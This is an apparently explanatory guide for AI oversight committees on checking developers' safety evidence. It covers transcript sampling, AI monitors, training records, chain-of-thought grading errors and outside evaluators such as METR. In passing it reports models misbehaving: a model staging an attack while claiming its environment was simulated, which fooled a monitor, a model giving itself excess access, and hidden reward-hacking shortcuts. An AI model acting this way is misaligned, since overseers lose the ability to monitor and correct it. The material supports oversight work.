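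Anthropic now thinks similar undiscovered problems are more likely in its other systems. It had overlooked the contractors' platforms altogether in its February risk report, and has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

Members could have found this gap by asking how many exchanges passed through each route to the model and how many of those the filters examined. The figures for the contractors' platforms would have shown millions of exchanges, none of them examined. Members can compare such figures themselves, but they would need an expert to confirm that the list of routes is complete.

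### What a random sample can find

A random sample is a poor way for a committee to find rare events when there are more transcripts than anyone can read.

Suppose that 10 of 141,000 transcripts show something seriously wrong, and an expert reads *n* of them chosen at random. Each bad transcript has a chance of *n*/141,000 of being in the sample. The chance that all ten are left out is therefore about

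(1 − *n*/141,000)¹⁰

With 500 transcripts, this comes to 0.965, so the expert has only about a 3.5% chance of seeing even one bad transcript. For a 95% chance, the expression must equal 0.05:

1 − *n*/141,000 = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.741

*n* ≈ 0.259 × 141,000 ≈ 36,500

Reading 36,500 transcripts would take one person about three years of full-time work at ten minutes each, which is optimistic for a run that lasted a day. Anthropic's July review found only six bad runs, and the expert would have to read about 55,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. The calculation also assumes that the expert recognises a bad transcript on sight.

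A sample of 500 transcripts with no bad ones is also weak evidence. By the 3/*n* rule used for test runs, it is consistent with a bad-transcript rate of up to 0.6%, or about 850 of the 141,000.

Sampling works much better when the problem is common. In AISI's tests, nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were bad, so a random sample of 11 would have included at least one of them about 95% of the time. An expert could read 11 transcripts, even long ones, in a few days. Random samples also work well for checking routine work such as grading. If the developer's graders mis-score one answer in ten, a random sample of 50 answers will almost certainly include a mistake.

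Members should still read a few random transcripts themselves, if only to ask better questions about the summary.

### Searching for something in particular

A targeted search covers only transcripts with some sign of trouble. Anthropic's scan for web addresses and similar signs left 2% of the transcripts, or 9.2 million, for Claude to read. At ten minutes each, a person would have needed more than 700 years of full-time work to read them, so this search still depended on AI.

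The choice of warning sign matters a lot. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that if the internet were real, its plan would be a real-world attack and "NOT okay". A search for phrases like that might have found the run within minutes, among many false alarms. But a model can do harm without writing such a phrase. It is harder for a model to keep its network connections out of a record, provided it can't access the system that makes the record.

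Members can suggest what to look for even if they don't know how to write a search. They can ask for every run in which a tester stopped the model early, or in which the model contacted something outside the test. The main weakness of a targeted search is that it can't find kinds of problems nobody thought of. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution, so it isn't surprising that nobody was searching for what happened in one.

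### Planting known cases

If a developer reports that a search of its transcripts found nothing, members need to know how often the search misses bad transcripts. An expert can estimate this by adding known bad transcripts to the pile without telling the searchers which ones they are. If the expert adds 60 and the search finds 57, it misses about 5% of cases like those. If it finds all 60, the miss rate could still be up to about 5% under the 3/*n* rule.

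Anthropic's wide search found the four known incidents again, which is a small, mildly reassuring test of the search. But a search that missed half of all such incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four, and the people who designed this one already knew what the four looked like.

The more closely planted cases resemble real ones, the better they test the search. If the expert writes crude examples, the search will look more effective than it is. Altered copies of real incidents are probably the best material, and the people who run the search shouldn't prepare them.

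The method also works on live safeguards. If someone had sent a harmless imitation of a dangerous request through the contractors' platform in May 2025, the filters' failure to flag it would have revealed the gap immediately, 11 months before Anthropic closed it. A committee could have its expert send a test request like this through every route to the model before each release, which would take a day or two at most.

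### Using AI to read the logs

An AI can read all the transcripts, which no committee's expert can, but it will flag some harmless ones and miss some harmful ones. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Given 141,000 transcripts, 10 of them harmful, it would flag about 1,410 harmless transcripts and nine harmful ones. At ten minutes each, an expert could read the flagged transcripts in about six weeks, compared with three years of random reading.

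Members need the 90% figure most and are least likely to hear it, because misses, unlike false alarms, aren't visible. Anthropic's August risk report has a section on tests of its automated monitors, so the company has measured at least some of this. Members can ask for the miss rate on cases that the monitor's designers hadn't seen.

A monitor that does well on ordinary cases can also fail badly on a serious one. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the transcripts of its first three incidents, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. When researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

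A model's reasoning can help an AI reader catch harm. In the incident with an internal research model, the same monitor raised the alarm largely because the model's reasoning identified the harm. Without that reasoning, the monitor would probably have missed the incident. An expert should therefore run the AI reader twice, with the reasoning and without it, and look at everything that either pass flags.

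Another risk of having Claude read transcripts of Claude is that two models with similar training may find the same bad excuse convincing. An expert working for the committee could use another company's model for some of the reading, if the developer can arrange that without exposing confidential material.

### Who picks the transcripts

All of these methods are less useful if the developer decides which transcripts the expert sees. The expert should choose them, but only after the developer has handed over a list of every run, with its date, length and model version, and a digital fingerprint of each transcript. If the developer knows the expert's choice before it hands over the list, it can leave out or edit an awkward run without anybody noticing.

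The expert should pick some transcripts at random, to estimate how common a problem is, and can pick the rest based on suspicion. Good places to start are very long runs, runs that ended abnormally, and runs from the week before the company changed a test. The agreement for METR's investigation of the Claude incidents gives it access to transcripts from outside the period when the incidents happened, so METR can check places Anthropic hadn't thought to look.

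An expert who searches separately can also estimate how many bad transcripts both searches missed, with a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose the developer finds 20 bad transcripts and the expert finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The expert found half of the developer's 20, so the expert's search probably finds about half of all bad transcripts, which suggests a total of about 30. Together they found 25, which leaves about five that neither search found.

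The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent, which they rarely are. Both tend to find the obvious cases and miss the well-hidden ones, so the true number is probably higher than the estimate. If the two lists barely overlap, members can still be fairly sure that many cases remain, and they have good reason to delay the release while someone looks for them.

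## Training data summaries and training records

Test transcripts show how a finished model behaves. To find out why it behaves that way, or whether it has learned to look safer than it is, an oversight body has to examine its training. A training data summary lists what the model learned from, such as websites, books and customers' chats. A training record documents how the developer taught the model, including the practice tasks, what earned a reward, what the engineers changed partway through, and what went wrong.

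Legislators have concentrated on data summaries, so developers now publish them. But most of the evidence about safety is in the training record, which usually stays inside the company. The EU's AI Act requires developers to keep a technical description of the training process ready for regulators, including what they designed the model to optimise for. An oversight body could start with that description.

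### What the public summaries contain

A company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe must publish a summary of its training content on an official form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives the purpose as transparency, largely so that copyright holders and other people with legal rights in the data can enforce them. Research into the risks of a model comes fourth in its list of five benefits. The form has three sections:

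- **General information:** the company, the model, the types of data (such as text or images), and the amount of each type within one of three very broad ranges.
- **Data sources:** the main datasets, the websites the company collected from, and general descriptions of everything else, including users' chats and text written by other AI models.
- **Data processing:** the steps the company took to comply with copyright law and remove illegal content.

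The form covers every stage of training, but not in much depth. A large company must list the top 10% of website domains it collected from, ranked by amount of content. It doesn't have to identify individual works or disclose the proportions in which it mixed its sources. It has to name another party's private dataset only if the dataset is already publicly known. It can describe licensed data very briefly.

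The EU's AI Office can check whether a company filled in the form correctly, and can fine the company if it didn't. It won't check whether the company trained on a particular work. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires similar information but provides no official form. Developers must post a high-level summary covering twelve points, including who owns the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, when the developer collected them, and how it cleaned them. The law sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition. In December 2025, xAI sued to overturn AB 2013, partly on the grounds that the disclosures would expose trade secrets.

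Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, contains a typical short summary. A safety reviewer would have a question about every item in it:

| What Anthropic disclosed | What a safety reviewer would ask |
|---|---|
| Public information from the internet | How much of it was about growing viruses or breaking into computers? |
| Non-public data from third parties | Did any come from biology laboratories or security companies? |
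| Data from paid contractors | What did their instructions tell them to reward? |
| Data from users who had opted in | Did it include successful attempts to misuse a model? |
| Data generated inside Anthropic | Which model wrote it, and what faults did that model have? |
| Filtering, including "classification" | What was the company looking for, and how much did it miss? |

This summary is adequate for a reader who wants to know whether Anthropic used customers' chats. But even a longer summary on the EU form would leave most of the right-hand column unanswered. For example, the form's question about illegal content doesn't cover the virology literature, because most papers on growing viruses are legal.

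### "We filtered out the dangerous material"

Filtering training data can work. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers at EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, some of them on data with documents about dangerous biology removed. Those models were much worse at answering questions about the subject, and it took a lot of further training on biology texts to add that knowledge. But they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so a filter offers less protection when a model can search the web.

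A company can truthfully say it filtered dangerous material from its training data even if the filter removed only one document. To support a claim that the filter worked, the company should provide a report that gives its definition of dangerous material, the number of documents removed from each source, and what a sample of the remaining documents contained. Members of the oversight body can read the definition themselves and check that the list of filtered sources is consistent with the list in the public summary. If a source appears only in the public summary, the company may have used it unfiltered.

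The oversight body needs to delegate the check of the filter's miss rate to an expert, who can plant known dangerous documents in the data, as with test transcripts, and count how many get through. Even a low miss rate can leave many dangerous documents in the training data. If the raw data held 100,000 of them and the filter caught 99%, the model was still trained on 1,000.

A filter is much weaker evidence when a company wants to remove a behaviour rather than a body of knowledge. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied fine-tuning at Google DeepMind in which a model learns from example answers that an older "teacher" model wrote. For two of the three unwanted traits they studied, confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail someone in a contrived scenario, they found small sets of prompts where dropping the examples built from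 those prompts didn't remove the trait, but having a different teacher write the answers did. They still don't know which features of the data carry the traits. An expert could therefore confirm that a company deleted every example of blackmail and learn little about whether the model would blackmail anyone.

To check a model for dangerous knowledge, members of the oversight body can skip most of the training summaries and records and look at the model's test score with its safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra's result on SecureBio's virology test shows that the model still has a lot of virology knowledge, whatever OpenAI filtered out of the training data.

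### "The test questions weren't in the training data"

A model trained on the answers to a test will do better on it. If the test measures dangerous capabilities, the error is fairly safe, because it makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A leaked alignment test is worse, since the model may have learned to behave well only on those questions.

Test authors often put a canary string, a unique run of characters, in their files so that developers can find those files and exclude them from training. According to Anthropic's April 2026 risk update, the company used these strings to keep public alignment tests out of Mythos Preview's training, and built no close copies of any alignment test for training. Searching for the string finds a test file but misses a question that someone has translated or pasted into a forum without the string.

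The supporting record is a log of searches for the strings and the wording of the questions, with the number of matches and what the company did about them. Members can read the log, but an expert has to rerun the searches to confirm it. The expert could also write 50 new questions of similar difficulty. If the model scores 90% on the published test and 60% on the new questions, it has probably seen the published ones.

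Training can also fit a model to a test without using any of its questions. If engineers run an alignment test every week and keep whichever changes raise the score, after a few months the score will partly reflect that selection rather than the model's alignment. Anthropic recognises this problem and keeps some of its tests and monitors out of the process. When early internal use of Mythos Preview revealed worrying behaviour, such as the model giving itself more access than it should have, the company added training tasks that penalised such behaviour. It designed those tasks to differ from its tests and didn't adjust them in response to test scores.

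An expert can count how often the company ran each test during training, if its systems log this, and see what changed afterwards. But members mostly have to trust that nobody used the scores to guide training. Anthropic cut some text from this part of its update to protect intellectual property, and a director could ask to read the removed text.

### "No training step rewarded hiding bad behaviour"

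Developers monitor their models' written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several AI companies and research groups, describes this as a promising but possibly fragile way to oversee models. Much of the risk to this method comes from reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts practice tasks and an automatic grader scores each attempt. If the grader has access to the reasoning, it may lower the score when the reasoning mentions a shortcut, such as rigging a check so that broken code passes. The model can then score higher by taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

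Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions also rose by 26% over the run. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

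The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so it isn't evidence that Gemini 4 Argon hides shortcuts. But a committee that saw only a chart of how often the model talked about cheating would have thought the training was going well. A data summary wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the company's mistake was in what it penalised, which didn't affect the list of websites and datasets.

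Anthropic made a similar mistake in training models that it went on to use. A technical error gave the reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning attempts, mostly in office work and the use of computer programs. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error mattered, but thinks it plausible that it affected the model's ability to reason out of sight or keep secrets.

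A list of every practice task, with the exact input its grader received, would expose such an error. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* estimates that reading 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught the 8% error, provided the reader knew what to look for. If an error affects 8% of inputs, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes no affected input is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. Reading the sample would take an expert a few hours.

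An earlier error at Anthropic affected fewer than 0.01% of the samples for Opus 4.6, so 100 random inputs would have had less than a 1% chance of including an affected one. Redwood Research suggests testing for such errors automatically by changing the written reasoning, leaving the rest of the attempt alone, and checking whether the grader's score changes. If it does, the grader has access to the reasoning.

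OpenAI ran its own automatic detector on past training and found that some graders had seen its models' reasoning too. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader handled 1.5% of attempts in part of the training. OpenAI concluded that the effect was probably small. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, and estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the added concern. However, the reviewers couldn't judge key claims until OpenAI added missing facts, and the evidence wouldn't convince anyone who suspected the company of reporting selectively. OpenAI also kept the total amount of reinforcement learning secret for commercial reasons, though it matters because even weak pressure can change a model if training goes on long enough. A committee member could ask for the figure in confidence.

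An expert can check the claim that no grader saw the model's reasoning. The broader claim that nothing in training rewarded concealment is harder to check, because a grader can reward deceit without seeing any reasoning. Anthropic's training monitor detected about 90% of the known shortcuts it was tested on, but it didn't reliably detect a model stating a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. Training on final answers can also change how a model reasons, and a new model can pick up habits of concealment by learning from an older model's writing. The oversight body has to take the broader claim on trust, and a developer that makes it without qualification is probably overstating what it knows.

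### Proving what a model was trained on

All these checks assume that the records belong to the model the company is about to release. A developer could hand over an immaculate dataset and have trained on something else. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed ways for a developer to prove which data produced a given model. In outline, a check of this kind works as follows:

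1. During training, the developer stores digital fingerprints of the data, the code and regular snapshots of the model, so that nobody can swap them later without detection.
2. A checker picks a few stretches of training at random, starts from the snapshot at the beginning of each one, and repeats the training with the listed data.
3. The checker compares the result with the next stored snapshot. The two should nearly match, though small differences in how chips round numbers prevent an exact match.
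4. The checker also tests whether each snapshot does unusually well on the data it had supposedly just seen, because models briefly overfit to recent data.

If a model cost $500 million to train, repeating 1% of the training would cost about $5 million and would have only a 1% chance of covering a single altered stretch. The overfitting test needs no retraining, so a checker can apply it much more widely, but it might still miss a few hundred secretly added documents.

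The checker also needs access to the data, code and snapshots, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Cryptographers have designed zero-knowledge proofs of training that would keep this material hidden. In 2024, a system called Kaizen needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a model with 10 million parameters. Leading models are many thousands of times larger and take a huge number of steps to train.

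No leading developer appears to have used any of these methods to satisfy an overseer. The research has mostly involved small models, although the non-profit Ai2 publishes the data, code and snapshots for its Olmo models, so outsiders could try a check on those. A committee can still ask a developer to store the fingerprints with a third party during training. This takes little effort, and nobody can do it convincingly afterwards. The fingerprints should cover the graders' code and inputs as well as the data. Otherwise, an expert could prove exactly what data a model was trained on and still miss a mistake like Google's.

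## Reports by outside evaluators

An oversight body that can't judge a test log or a training record will usually ask for a report by someone who can. Its members may not follow the evaluator's experiments, but they can check four things about the report without technical skill:

- **Scope:** which model and which dangers the report covers.
- **Access:** what the evaluators saw, and for how long.
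- **Independence:** what money or other ties connect the evaluators to the developer.
- **Freedom to publish:** who could change the text or block it.

METR (2026) answered all four near the top of its summary of a pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. The evaluation was preliminary and covered only the model's ability to do AI research. METR relied mainly on scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member, all supplied by Anthropic. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic didn't pay for the work. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text for the system card.

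The summary is mostly METR's opinion of Anthropic's data about one danger, and Anthropic had a chance to change the wording. The opinion may still be right. But if a briefing says only that "METR independently evaluated the model", members of the oversight body will probably imagine a much bigger evaluation.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has examined Anthropic's safety claims in depth five times since October 2025, on different terms each time.

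| Published | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The full risk report, an internal review of it, sample test data, written answers and interviews | Review before publication, to catch leaks |
| March 2026 | The full risk report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | Could redact text or veto publication |
| May 2026 | An unpublished supplement, with the questions from a staff survey and some internal monitoring results | Could redact text or veto publication |
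| October 2026 | The internal version of the risk report | Could veto publication |
| November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews, over 11 weeks at the company | Could redact anything that wasn't already public |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might, acting on their own, contribute to a later catastrophe. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals by something like instinct, without writing them in its reasoning, and that Anthropic's tests could then miss them.

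During that review, Anthropic told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer seems to have been an honest mistake, but it would have gone uncorrected if METR had accepted it. METR had to accept other answers that it couldn't directly verify, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into the newer model. It also acknowledged that its methods wouldn't withstand a developer that set out to game the review.

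METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) dealt with the same kind of risk from Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but had two large objections. The model might have recognised the alignment tests as tests, and Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of what the model could do. At Anthropic's request, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how training had changed.

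Anthropic also privately admitted to METR that one of its published experiments had methodological problems. The experiment tested how well the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed, and the model had probably done worse than the published score. This made METR a little less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had errors nobody had caught.

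The May review covered a different risk, that the model could automate research. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees on whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR found that the lowest answer on the form was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the result would have looked the same if all 16 had put the chance at 40%.

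Five of the 16 participants first gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five by direct message, and four of them then chose "unlikely". The fifth never directly answered the question. Anthropic nevertheless reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) called this a miscount and classed it as a significant issue. A committee member could have found all of this in an hour with the survey form and the 16 answers, including who changed theirs and when.

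METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. In March, METR also said it would have been less confident without several weeks of uneventful public use. An overseer deciding whether to release a model can't have that kind of evidence, so a reviewer's agreement may be less reassuring before a release than after one.

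In October, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

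### The assessment from inside the company

The November assessment was narrower and dealt with how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

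With the same access, METR also reviewed what Anthropic had said in August about the risks from automated R&D. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, although Anthropic had said they hadn't.

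Anthropic's public report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic expressed less certainty in the unredacted text. It gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

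Comparing the two versions takes no expertise. Anthropic's directors and trustees receive both the full report and the public one, so any of them could have compared the two sentences in August and asked why the doubt was missing from one. If a member has time for only one check on a redacted document, it should probably be this comparison. Cuts that all make the company look better are a problem, even if each has a respectable reason.

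In mid-October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff now had access much like an employee's. They work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can still require some redactions. This is progress, because METR had said in March that it wanted to get rid of the veto.

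Evaluators who spend months with a company's staff learn where the records are, but they also make friends and get job offers. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the November team had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague who didn't have the conflict. Financial auditors face the same problem, and US law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step down after five years. A committee could ask for a similar rotation, or for evaluators to wait a year after finishing before they join the developer.

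### Four companies in one exercise

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' wishes. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. METR could also state that, with exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

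The scope of this exercise is valuable because it includes internal deployment, which a review tied to a release usually misses. An oversight body can also use a report on several companies to judge its own company. If three developers handed over something that the fourth refused to share, the fourth's committee can ask why, and the company can no longer answer that nobody in the industry shares it. However, the exercise was a voluntary pilot covering four weeks, and the companies have since replaced the models it examined. By December, it is therefore useful to a member mainly as a precedent for access.

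METR has also attacked two companies' monitoring systems. In March, one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the monitoring that Anthropic uses on its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR's *Updates* page lists a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI in October, in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research also found new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live systems, but METR hasn't verified that, according to Bot Mutiny.

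Exercises like these suit a lay committee. They need only one or two people for three weeks, and they produce a list of specific weaknesses instead of the opinion a document review produces. Members can keep the list and ask at each meeting which weaknesses remain and who retested the ones that were fixed. If the developer retested its own fixes, the committee can bring the evaluator back for a few days to check them.

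### Why companies redact, and what readers lose

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic again cites misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons for not publishing all of its safety evidence. Its solution is to let evaluators see much more than the public does and have them publish evidence and "reasoned conclusions".

Redaction did little harm in the early reviews. Anthropic redacted five passages from the risk report that METR reviewed in March, and METR thought that publishing them would have disadvantaged the company somewhat without much improving the public's understanding. However, METR thought that Anthropic could have published some information from one passage with little disadvantage to itself, and that the label on another redaction was incomplete.

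For METR's November assessment, by contrast, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. The evidence it couldn't discuss includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

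Anthropic's reason is serious, because a description of exactly how a company doubled its pace would help competitors, and anyone worried about the speed of AI development should hesitate before demanding its publication. The reason was also convenient for a company about to sell shares. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered, since Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's agreement.

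METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure how to put it together. Readers can't check whether they would have interpreted the evidence differently, so they have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like.

As METR got deeper access, its reports relied more on material it couldn't publish. This is a problem for the public, but an oversight body can avoid it because its members can read the evaluator's full text in confidence. Any Anthropic director could use METR's table of missing evidence as a list of what to request.

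### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues, whose January 2026 paper made the case for independent audits, proposed four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much an audit can establish. Unlike the accountants' limited and reasonable assurance, these levels depend mainly on how far the auditors must rely on the company's word. In rough outline, they are:

| Level | How the auditors work | What they could rule out |
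|---|---|---|
| 1 | A fixed period examining particular systems, with limited inside access and heavy use of information the company supplies | Errors that are visible in what they see, if the company is honest |
| 2 | Much more inside information, including on how the whole company manages risk, and less reliance on its statements | Many honest mistakes and careless omissions across the company |
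| 3 | Deep access over a long period, with independent evidence for the main claims | Most serious attempts by the company to mislead them |
| 4 | Continuous verification designed to withstand deception | Even a determined and well-resourced attempt to mislead them |

The authors consider level 1 close to the best current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers. They want the most advanced companies to reach level 2 soon. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. Governments might want level 4 checks for a treaty between countries that distrust each other.

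METR's first four reviews of Anthropic are around level 1. The evaluators asked good questions and sometimes got Anthropic to correct itself, but they mostly worked from what it gave them. The November assessment, with its 11 weeks of access, interviews and internal data, comes closer to level 2, but it covered only one question, and a level 2 audit would look at the whole company. Partway through, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR hadn't yet reached any conclusion. A level 3 auditor would need the right to finish a check like that even if the company objected.

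Committee members can ask an evaluator, "If the company had wanted to hide something from you, would you have found it?" Today an honest evaluator will nearly always say no, or probably not. The committee should then record that it is assuming the company was honest with the evaluator, because nothing in the report establishes that.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A well-known case from 2024 shows how much an undisclosed contract can matter. That November, the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, hundreds of new and very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI. The best models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%.

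Epoch's contract barred it from disclosing that OpenAI had funded the work until about the time of o3's launch, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known who was paying. OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch was holding back. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems and solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, conceded in January 2025 that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about the partnership.

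Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%, lower than OpenAI had reported. But OpenAI had used a different version of the model with more computing power, and a different selection of problems, so the gap isn't evidence of cheating. The arrangement still did damage, because outsiders couldn't rule cheating out. They had believed the test was independent, and the person who could have corrected them was under contract not to.

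FrontierMath measured how good a model was, so OpenAI gained from a high score. A developer usually gains from a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities, and an evaluator who wants to be hired again might not try very hard to find them. Members can ask the evaluator who paid for the work, who owns the test questions, and who has seen the answers. They should also ask whether the agreement with the company contains anything the evaluator isn't allowed to disclose, since even an evaluator bound to secrecy can answer "yes" to that.

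METR takes no money from the companies it assesses. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so losing a developer's goodwill would not threaten its funding. It does accept free use of the companies' models and depends on them for access, and it acknowledged in November that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. The record with Anthropic is encouraging so far. METR published an unwelcome review in May, and by August its staff were working inside the company.

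Few evaluators have that kind of funding. By Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it. Anthropic names Accenture as one evaluator. In December 2025, Accenture, a consulting firm, announced a partnership with Anthropic to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude and sell services based on it. Accenture is large enough not to need Anthropic's business, but a committee would want to know whether its evaluators are separate from the people who sell those services.

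Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, thinks that evaluators' skill and the repeatability of their tests matter in addition to access, EconoTimes reports. Only a handful of organisations can test a leading model for dangerous abilities, and most of them already work with the developers. A committee that insists on an evaluator with no ties may end up with one that lacks the skill to test the model properly. It would usually do better to pick a skilled evaluator with some ties, have it disclose those ties in writing, and have a second evaluator repeat the most important part of the work.

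### Reporting to the oversight body

METR discussed drafts of its reviews with the developer before publishing them. The oversight body had no role in the process, so its directors learned only what the public learned, unless someone sent them more. If the evaluator reported to the oversight body instead, the same work would be a delegated check. The White House accord gives directors at six companies a reason to ask for this now.

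Four terms would do most of the work:

1. The body approves the evaluator and the list of questions before the work begins.
2. The evaluator sends its first full draft to the body and the developer on the same day.
3. The developer can correct errors and mark text as confidential, but it can't remove anything from the body's copy.
4. The evaluator meets the body at least once without management in the room.

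An evaluator's first draft is useful because developers improve their reports in response to criticism. An earlier version of METR's pilot review raised six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version raised three significant issues and nine minor ones. In March, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones after Anthropic revised its report. Such revisions are good, but someone who reads only the last version will think the developer's original work was better than it was. METR now publishes both versions, and METR (2026) recommends the earlier one to readers.

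If developers object that part-time overseers don't know enough to choose an evaluator, the overseers could ask two or three evaluators to name others they would trust to check their work. A stronger objection is that a confidential report to a committee might replace a public one. METR's reports have influence partly because anyone can read them, and a committee that receives a damning report in private can withhold it. A body that commissions a report should therefore agree from the start that a version will be published, and that the evaluator may say publicly whether the cuts changed the overall impression it gives.

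Time is a harder constraint. METR began its pilot review on 20 August 2025 and published it on 28 October. The March review took one month and the May review took two. A company won't delay every release that long, particularly when it releases a new model every few weeks. The oversight body could have an evaluator work inside the company all year, as METR now does at Anthropic, and ask that evaluator for a short opinion before each release. The opinion would probably be much like the Mythos 5.1 summary, but its author would know the company much better.

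### Judgement and candour

Even if the scope is right, the access is deep, nobody has paid the evaluator, and the committee has the full text, members still have to trust the evaluator's judgement. METR's central figure for Anthropic's acceleration was 1.9, but other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmark scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up and called that guess substantially uncertain. Other experts might have chosen different numbers from the same data. Brinsa notes that the main conclusion was the view of "most" of the METR staff who worked on it, so a committee member can ask what the others thought.

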